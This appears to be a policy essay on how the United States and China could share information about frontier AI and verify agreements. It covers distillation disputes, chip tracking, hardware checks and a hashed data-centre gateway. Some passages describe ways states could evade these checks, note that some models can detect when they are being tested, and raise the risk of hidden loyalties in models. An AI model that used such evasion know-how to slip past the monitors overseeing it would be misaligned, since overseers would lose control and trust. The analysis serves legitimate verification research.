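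American and Chinese researchers publish much of what they find, often together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. A patient reader can learn a lot from open documents. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in November 2026, reporters used more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to piece together how Chinese developers train their models on answers from American ones.

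Outside evaluators see more, though on the companies' terms. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, recently wrote a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the evaluators had to justify each question by its connection to that risk, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they liked. For months only a few people at METR could discuss the full material. All four companies said their models did not reason in a form that people cannot read, but a Chinese analyst would have only the companies' word for this.

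These sources leave out much of what a frightened rival would want to know. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, and by then they may be using a better one internally. Armed forces say little about what they do with AI. Outsiders cannot tell how much access a government has to a company's best model, or whether the government's version will do things that the public version refuses to do. Without this information, Chinese military researchers have little reason to stop treating Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power.

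### From incident notices to research logs

The two countries could show each other more. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks for a state that works with a rival on AI safety. The work may make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The table shows how these risks apply to eight possible disclosures, from least to most intrusive. The last column gives a rough judgement based on the two countries' positions in late 2026.

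| Disclosure | Fear it addresses | What it may give away | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | An accident is really an attack | What a system can do and how it escaped | United States |
| Evaluation methods | The rival tests carelessly | Ways to bring out a model's full abilities | The country with better tests |
| Evaluation results | The rival is further ahead than it looks | A country's exact position and its weak points | Unclear |
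| Rules on military use | AI will start or widen a war | Limits that an enemy could exploit | The country that obeys its rules |
| Chip and data-centre declarations | The rival is building up in secret | Targets and supply routes | China |
| Notice of large training runs | A sudden leap | Timing and ambition | The leader |
| On-site observers | The declarations are false | Hardware, security and other work at the site | The country with more to hide there |
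| Research logs | A secret breakthrough | The methods themselves | The leader |

An incident notice can be brief. The government sending it has to say what happened and that nobody ordered it, but not how the system broke into a network, because that would help others repeat the attack. The United States and China announced a channel for such notices in September 2026. Bucknall and colleagues point out that governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident and how serious one must be before they report it. American companies probably have more to reveal, because they run the most capable models. China's difficulty is different, because a company that has released a model's weights may never hear that something went wrong with a copy.

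Sharing evaluation methods has an encouraging precedent from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of its electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Methods for testing AI are harder to share safely because they can show a rival how to improve its models. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers then built that instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous skill can also help someone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues therefore see less risk in sharing the software that runs tests, or in working together on tests for false and biased content.

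A rival could learn from evaluation results how far a country has got, which may reassure the rival or, if the race is close, make it speed up. China would give up very little by sharing results for published models, since the United States can download many of the best Chinese models and test them itself. China usually has to use American models through their owners' services, which may not accept Chinese customers. Results for unreleased models would be more useful and much more sensitive. Cyber-attack tests are the most awkward, because estimating the damage a model could do may require detailed knowledge of a country's own networks.

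A government could publish rules on which decisions its commanders may leave to AI and who has to approve an attack. This would reveal almost nothing about its technology. Publishing the rules would put the country at a disadvantage if it follows them, because an enemy that knows a weapon will wait for human approval can try to act before the approval comes. A country that intends to ignore its rules loses nothing by publishing them, so they are poor evidence of its intentions.

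A state that declared its chips would address the fear of a secret build-up, and its rival could check the declaration against other records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through the customer records of Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still matter. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, for example, 300,000 would be untraced.

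China would probably lose more from such a declaration because some of its companies rely on computing abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad that use advanced Nvidia chips. A list of chips in China would omit these, and a complete list would show Washington where to apply pressure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

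Washington may soon get some of this information anyway. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some of their operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and their applications will presumably show who is renting what. China has no comparable information about American companies' computing. For the United States, the main drawback of a declaration would be giving a possible attacker a list of addresses. Satellites already show the largest sites, so revealing which of them do military work would be more sensitive than revealing where they are.

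States could give each other advance notice of large training runs, as Cold War armies did of their exercises. This could prevent an alarming surprise, but rivals could use the notice to decide when to speed up their own work, and saboteurs could use it to time an attack. A rule based on the amount of computing would also miss some important work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained to VOA that pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, takes a great deal of computing. Post-training, which improves its performance on particular tasks, depends more on good data. A developer could therefore use post-training to make a model considerably more capable without having to give notice.

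Observers could check declarations and notices on site, with or without monitoring devices. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware, its security systems and their vulnerabilities. China might have an extra reason to keep American visitors out, because they could see how often its training runs failed. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese computing systems can sustain long training runs.

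Even an observer in the building might not notice that researchers had found a much better way to train a model. The evidence would be in their research logs, which include their code, experiments and results. Opening the logs would directly address the fear of a secret breakthrough, but anyone who read them could copy the method.

### A plan to publish nearly everything

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, accepts this cost. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement to the plan compares four regimes for AI research.

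| Regime | What may leave the research data centres | New models? | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, and researchers going home | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | No research findings, and no researchers | Yes | About 14% |
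| Shutdown | Nothing, since there is no large-scale AI research | No | None, since nobody makes any |

In the first three regimes, finished models also go to separate data centres that serve the public. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would live at the site and could not send information out. This would be very hard on them, and each government would have to rely on auditors who could tell it very little. A shutdown needs the least access, because each side could enforce it through chip declarations and physical inspections without seeing any code.

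The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency, which would divide computing between two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for consumers, businesses and robots. Users could send any request, but only verified model outputs could leave, a rule meant to prevent theft of the weights. Research and development data centres would do all the training and experiments. Companies would still own the research and development centres and run them side by side on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged its work.

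The logs would go into two databases. The first would hold the weights, some of the training data and certain settings, and no human could read it directly. The second would hold everything else, including code and the written reasoning of AI systems. Members of the public could request material from the second database, or buy computing time on the campus and run their own experiments on the newest models. A copy of everything released would go into a free public archive.

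As a further defence against theft, only about one megabyte of data per second could leave the campus, and people would bid for a share of it. The limit would slow a thief down but not stop one, since a thief with the whole channel could send out one terabyte of model weights in about 12 days. The plan therefore also depends on people noticing what is in the outgoing files.

The AI Futures Project calls its estimates of leakage very rough and says its members are not security experts. Much would stay secret even under total transparency, because some progress consists of better training data and settings, which the regime would not publish. Suppose a year of research lets developers train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power, which amounts to two successive halvings. If the leakage percentages apply to those halvings, a secret project elsewhere that used only what leaked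 would need about 40 per cent of the original computing power under total transparency, 52 per cent under filtered transparency and 82 per cent under algorithmic security. On these numbers, filtering reports gives little protection, because researchers remember ideas and take them home.

The AI Futures Project wants this openness mainly because it worries that governments and companies will make bad decisions about dangerous research. Reassuring China is a secondary purpose. At present, an official who wants advice on the newest systems has to ask the companies that built them. If the evidence were public, academics and competing companies could point out mistakes, and many more researchers could work on making the systems safe.

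METR's experience supports this part of the case. When the evaluators could finally talk to a wider circle, people raised many considerations that the small group had missed. Planned Obsolescence relays a friend's comparison of the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

The plan would also make secret research less rewarding. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can watch for signs of trouble, but a company might abandon readable reasoning if it expected a competitor to do so first. With open logs, it could see that no competitor was trying, and it would gain little by trying itself because everyone could copy the result. Cheating would be riskier too, since a country planning a forbidden training run would have to fool everyone who might study the logs, not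 just a few overworked auditors. Openness would also make it harder to hide loyalties in a model, such as a tendency to favour its developer or a particular government.

The main objection is that total transparency would also help whoever was cheating. A secret laboratory could take methods from the public archive and run them on chips that investigators had failed to find. The AI Futures Project replies that the agreement would steer companies away from new algorithms and towards improving models with more computing power, which a secret laboratory would lack. This is a good answer as long as powerful AI needs an enormous number of chips. If someone on an open campus discovered a method that needed very few, publishing it might let the secret laboratory build powerful AI with the chips it had. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's members disagreed about secret projects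 and still have "substantial uncertainty".

The United States would give up more than China, because American companies would lose their most valuable secrets and the country would lose much of its lead. Planned Obsolescence calls this "a very tall order" and expects the world to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project itself expects resistance from leading companies and much of the American executive branch. It also warns that companies might avoid research likely to make their models look bad, since they could not hide the results.

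A government could stop publishing at any time, as Russia did with its missile data in 2023, but it could not take back what its rival had already learned. The leader therefore takes the greater risk by going first. But if it opens its logs, the rival has less to fear, because a lead that depends on secret methods would soon disappear. The rival would still want to know what the leader's government did with finished models. Under the plan, work on robots, chip manufacture or dangerous pathogens would leave a record. Ordinary users could have complete privacy only with models behind the frontier.

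### What a model's answers give away

AI 2040 would keep the weights secret but let people keep using frontier models. The American quarrel with China over distillation suggests that use alone can transfer a good deal of capability. To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. In a 2024 example described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, without needing to see o1's weights or code.

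American complaints grew louder in 2026. In February Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Lawfare reports. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out from heavy ordinary use. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

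On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese AI companies in an advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it took from American models. They also said the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

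China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reported that the ministry also objected to American companies' restrictions on where people may use their models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but repeated that it was willing to discuss AI. Chinese officials had been less combative in private. Reuters reported that at talks in Chengdu in July they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

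The two sides also disagree about how much distillation achieves. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 model improved because its design changed. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because most of the evidence is in private company records. But the Shanghai paper shows that answers from a strong model make useful training data, and American companies would hardly try so hard to stop distillation if it did not work.

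This makes joint testing riskier than it looks. A thorough evaluation can involve thousands of questions, about as many as the Shanghai researchers needed. If the United States let Chinese evaluators question an unreleased model, it would have to assume they might keep the answers and train on them. It could require them to work on American computers and take away only scores, but the evaluators would then have to trust those computers.

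Some defences against distillation could also damage transparency. The September advisory suggests that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A Chinese analyst who was only trying to find out what an American model could do might then unknowingly get a false picture. Anthropic's newer measures seem less harmful. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that prevents users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning but does not falsify its answers.

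### Answering one question at a time

Most of these costs arise because a rival learns more than it needs to know. In structured transparency, two rivals agree on a question and arrange for one to learn the answer without seeing the other's underlying data. Suppose the United States and China agree on an upper limit on the size of training runs. Each wants to know whether any run at a particular data centre in the other country exceeded the limit, but neither wants to show the other its records.

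*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the problem into five parts and compares each to a precaution for sending a letter. Input privacy, the envelope, would keep the records hidden during the check. Output privacy, like leaving sensitive details out of the letter, stops inspectors from working out what else the records contain from the answer they receive. Input verification, the signature, shows that the records are genuine. Output verification, the wax seal, shows that nobody has tampered with the answer. Flow governance, a safe with a combination lock, determines who can receive the answer or change the question.

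Output privacy is hard to protect even if every answer is yes or no. An inspector who could keep changing the limit might first ask whether any run was larger than half the possible maximum, then ask about a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so 20 answers would reveal the size of the largest run to within about a millionth of the possible maximum. The two sides would therefore have to agree on both the questions and how many each side could ask.

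Privacy also makes verification harder, because an inspector who cannot see the records is less likely to notice a forgery. If the parties can solve this problem, smaller countries may also be able to check for themselves whether the two great powers are keeping their agreement. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) argues that these technologies could let small actors audit information they have no right to see.

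Eric Drexler, who proposed active shields in the 1980s, wants rival states to use the idea for weapons as well as for AI. He set it out in an essay of July 2024 and returned to it in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. There he argues that no state can know whether it would win an AI arms race, since each is unsure what the next systems will do and what its rival has built or stolen. He thinks this uncertainty can be useful, because a state that became certain it was losing might do something desperate, perhaps even use nuclear weapons. He therefore proposes "constrained opacity", in which states keep many of their secrets but verify particular limits on what their weapons can do. A country could show, without revealing how its missile defence worked, that it was too small to stop a full retaliatory strike.

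Drexler's proposal fits the evidence that knowing a rival's exact position can make a close race more dangerous. But it may come too late. He expects AI to make provably secure software possible first, and then structured transparency, which depends on it. By the time the tools for transparency were ready, one country might already be far enough ahead to refuse to use them.

Structured transparency also works only when people know what to ask. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the size of training runs have a clear question to answer, but METR's evaluators had to plan their questions in advance, which left them little room to discover dangers nobody had thought of. It is also hard to write a question that would reveal whether a government intends to exploit a decisive advantage.

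One possible remedy is to let an AI system do the exploring. *Defense favoured coordination* suggests that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries for information that is now too sensitive to share. Such a system might read a laboratory's complete logs, follow up anything suspicious and report only whether it had found a violation. But both governments would have to believe that it did not favour the country that built it or pass secrets to either of them in its reports.

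## How could a rival check what it is told?

A state can answer agreed questions about its AI without showing its records, but its rival still needs a reason to believe the answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal check would show a state that its rival is following the rules while keeping both states' most important secrets safe. Some proposed methods need little more than inspectors and cameras, while others depend on devices that nobody has built.

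Most of the proposals concentrate on chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two main reasons. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Computing on that scale is detectable, whereas a secret algorithm may fit on a memory stick.

### Four questions and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagine a state that declares its large stocks of chips and what it uses them for. Its rival then has four questions:

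- Did the chips really do the declared work?
- Does that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other large-scale work?
- Does the state have a large stock of chips that it did not declare?

A state that wants to cheat needs to escape detection on only one of these questions. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of the violations covered by the first three questions but only 20 per cent of secret data centres. The state would build a secret data centre and probably get away with it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists the same needs more simply, saying that a verifier has to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do.

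Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of intelligence agencies.

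If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it about 88 per cent of the time. But the layers may share weaknesses. For example, the taps and the sensors may send their readings to the same trusted computers for analysis, and a flaw in those computers would weaken both layers.

### How large a secret stock would matter?

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with as many as 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Assume that an advanced chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of this. With n chips, the forbidden run takes

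$$t = \frac{5\times10^{26}}{n \times 10^{15}\times 0.4}\ \text{seconds}$$

With ten thousand chips, a cheating state would take about four years to train the model, which would probably be obsolete by then. With a hundred thousand, it would take about 145 days. To finish within a year, it would need about 40,000, so inspectors would have to be able to find a secret stock of roughly that size.

Better algorithms shrink it. The table shows by how much when developers need only a quarter, and then a tenth, of the operations to train an equally good model.

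| Operations needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 years | 145 days | 40,000 |
| 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 year | 36 days | 10,000 |
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 145 days | 14 days | 4,000 |

The states could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Faster chips would have a similar effect. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They think it should instead let governments watch the frontier, understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

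The calculation also assumes that the chips are in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, but if the technique improves, a state could cheat by splitting training across several sites, each too small to attract attention.

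### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for international agreements and asked at what size of data centre the checks would stop working. (GPUs are the chips most developers use to train AI.) They are most confident about tracking new chips, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and if that failed, governments could halt production.

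This would be harder to arrange for chips that China makes itself, because Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments enforce the rules at home, and do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unexplained. The AI Futures Project's more hopeful estimate implies about 300,000. In the example, a million chips in one place could finish the forbidden run in about two weeks.

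Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each about as fast as the chip in the example, draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have similar limits, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

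Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody was trying to hide them. A state that was trying might conceal a site with anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000, though the upper end would be difficult. In the example, a forbidden run would take four years with 10,000 H100s and five months with 100,000. So the evidence does not yet support confidence that inspectors could find every stock that mattered. The evidence is also thin, because the estimate of 10,000 rests on one open study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

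Inspectors could also check a chip's location by having a server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a cheat can delay the reply but not speed it up. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, provided nobody has copied the chip's secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method would help inspectors notice if a declared chip had left the country, but it would not help them find a chip whose owner never answers.

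### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors could check that a declared training run happened by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, start from the saved copy, and train with the declared data and code to see whether the result roughly matched the next saved copy. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. But a developer might be able to fabricate a record that passes, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this.

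The repeat would need computers that both states trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster in which the verifying state supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected state controls the building. A large amount of data could go in, but the inspected state would let out little more than a verdict.

Repeating the declared work does not show whether the chips also did something else. To detect other work, inspectors could measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Chips secretly doing extra work might use more power than the declared work needs, or the declared work might seem to take longer than it should. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from such signs and from records of how hard the chips were working. But the owners of those computers were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically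 tested it against owners who are.

The same percentage error matters more as data centres grow. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work in a centre with a million chips, the remaining one per cent would be equivalent to a secret site with 10,000 chips. Brundage's proposal to reduce "dark compute" to a tolerable remainder therefore has to be judged by the absolute size of that remainder, since even a tiny percentage may be enough to train a dangerous model.

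A limit on the number of operations in a run is much easier to enforce than a rule against dangerous models. Inspectors can calculate that number once they know the run's data and the model's design. But testers may fail to bring out a dangerous ability that a model has, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate problem.

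### Checks built into the hardware

Confidential computing would let two parties use each other's data without seeing it. Both approve a program and supply encrypted data. The hardware runs the program in a protected area that even the hardware's owner should not be able to read, and signs the result. A developer could supply a model this way, and a foreign government could supply the tests to run on it. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot project with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Chip designers including Nvidia and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of it.

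These products were not designed for chips owned by a government that may want to cheat. Hardware security has a mixed record even against people with little money. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Intel later reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing products. Some flaws are in the physical design and can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

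Scale is another difficulty. Ansari, relying on an earlier account, reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would allow this. Newer chips may therefore have removed part of the problem. But a frontier training run involves thousands of chips, and inspectors would need a trustworthy record covering all of them.

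Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. This processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, count the operations, and produce a signed record. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the first ones to compromise on security. Ansari classes FlexHEGs as plausible but without a working prototype, and notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much they would slow the chip down.

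A device that can refuse work also gives power to whoever writes its rules. If it needed regular permission from abroad, a foreign government could switch off a country's AI in a crisis. The designers suggest that changes to the rules should require the consent of all or most of the governments in a group. Ansari classes such joint control as speculative. Governments would more easily accept a device that only kept records, though they would have to decide for themselves how to respond to a violation.

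### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that monitors a whole data centre's connection to the outside world. The device would provide evidence about whether the declared work was genuine and whether the chips had done anything else. Other methods would be needed to establish whether the work was allowed and whether other data centres existed.

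The device depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a larger piece of data. If the data change, the hash changes too, and nobody can calculate the data back from the hash. The process has six steps:

1. The owner closes every other connection to the data centre, and physical monitoring confirms that no others exist.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that a sender could otherwise choose freely and use as a code. It often needs random numbers for this, which the two states produce together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither state can control the result.
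3. The gateway holds messages for an instant and sends them on at fixed times, so that pauses between them cannot carry a code.
4. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the rival. A simple optical part splits the beam of light in the cable and gives the owner a copy, which lets the owner confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The owner stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
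6. The rival picks some hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same hash. The rival learns whether it does, but never sees the data.

The main attraction is that neither state has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with, because each uses its own equipment to watch what the untrusted parts do. The rival also needs to check only a random sample of the records. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hard drives to store a year's output from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than one per cent of the data centre's cost.

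The gateway is only a design so far. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

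The content of the messages is harder to check. When a facility repeats a model's work, small differences in how chips round numbers can change the answer, so the check has to tolerate some variation, and a cheat could hide information in that variation. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent such leaks, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in April 2026. Even then, the gateway could miss a secret computation whose result was only a few words long, unless inspectors also checked what the chips inside were doing.

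### What people can reveal

A secret project also has to keep its staff quiet. If each of 500 people independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 92 per cent. With only 50 people, it would be about 22 per cent. The figures are invented, and people who fear for their families do not decide independently, but the calculation shows why a large project is hard to conceal. The Soviet biological weapons programme nevertheless stayed hidden for years.

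*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, or work permanently at a site, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

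None of this needs new technology, but its value depends on the country. A Chinese engineer would risk much more by reporting a state project to foreigners than an American would by reporting a bank. As AI takes over more of the research, a project may also employ fewer people who could report it.

Sensor readings and people's reports will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response. The rival could first ask for an explanation, then demand a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the data centre, and only later impose penalties. The states would do well to agree on these steps in advance, since a government that has never discussed what to do about an odd power reading may assume the worst.

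### What exists and what does not

The table combines Ansari's ratings with the other researchers' accounts.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Declared chips and sites | Ready to use |
| Satellites and power records | Very large secret sites | Ready to use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any violation | Ready to use, but results are unpredictable |
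| Register of chips | Missing or undeclared chips | Could follow soon |
| Timing a chip's replies | Rough location of known chips | Software version could follow soon |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared work is genuine | Needs research |
| Sensors that account for all computing | Hidden work on declared chips | Sensors exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Confidential computing | Declared work and test results | On sale and tried in pilots, but not secure enough for a treaty |
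| FlexHEGs | Declared and hidden work | Needs research |
| Gateway with hashes | Declared and hidden work | Design and simulation only |

The methods that would reveal the most about a chip's work while protecting its owner's secrets are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features for their chips, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more companies and become harder to track.

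Ansari thinks governments can shorten the wait by accepting a lower standard. A device does not have to be impossible to break into if inspectors can be sure of noticing any break-in, which is roughly how nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras. This seems sensible for a first agreement, though inspectors would have to return to check the device. An agreement in the next few years would have to depend mainly on inspectors, satellites and informants.

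### What chips cannot reveal

Developers test many new ideas on very few chips. Scher reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations. At the speed in the example, eight chips would finish that in less than four days. No known method could find every group of eight chips in the world. A secret laboratory could make considerable progress this way, though it would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas still worked in larger tests, since many fail there.

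In 2025 Scher and other MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. It would restrict research as well as chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 1/500 of the limit in the example, and monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup>. The rules would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and owners would have to move these chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

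Satellites would be almost useless at that scale. The agreement would have to rely on honest initial declarations, sales records and people willing to talk, and some small clusters could easily go undetected. But the threshold is low because a higher one would leave more room for secret experiments.

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research. One is to have AI systems read a company's code and report only what breaks the rules. Another is to examine training runs in monitored data centres for new methods. A secret laboratory might invent such a method with a few hidden chips, but it could not then use the largest data centres to exploit it. Scher estimates that a legal ban could reduce work on frontier AI to one to ten per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. He also warns that a government could use the same surveillance to suppress legitimate science or political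 opponents.

Inspectors could also lose track of a model after they approve it. A state could train a model openly, pass every test and then hand the weights to its armed forces. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the layers that Baker and colleagues propose mainly cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months. As a possible remedy, they suggest encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can use them. This would require the most advanced and least mature hardware checks, and it would not protect models whose weights anyone can already download.

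Inspectors also cannot measure what a government intends. They might establish that a state was not training a forbidden model, and so was probably not about to obtain a decisive advantage, which could reassure a rival for a while. But a state with a million declared chips could expel the inspectors and finish the training run in the example in about two weeks. The United States had years to respond when Russia stopped sending its missile data, but here the rival would have to decide within days whether the expulsion was a political protest or the start of a bid for dominance.

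### Building the tools together

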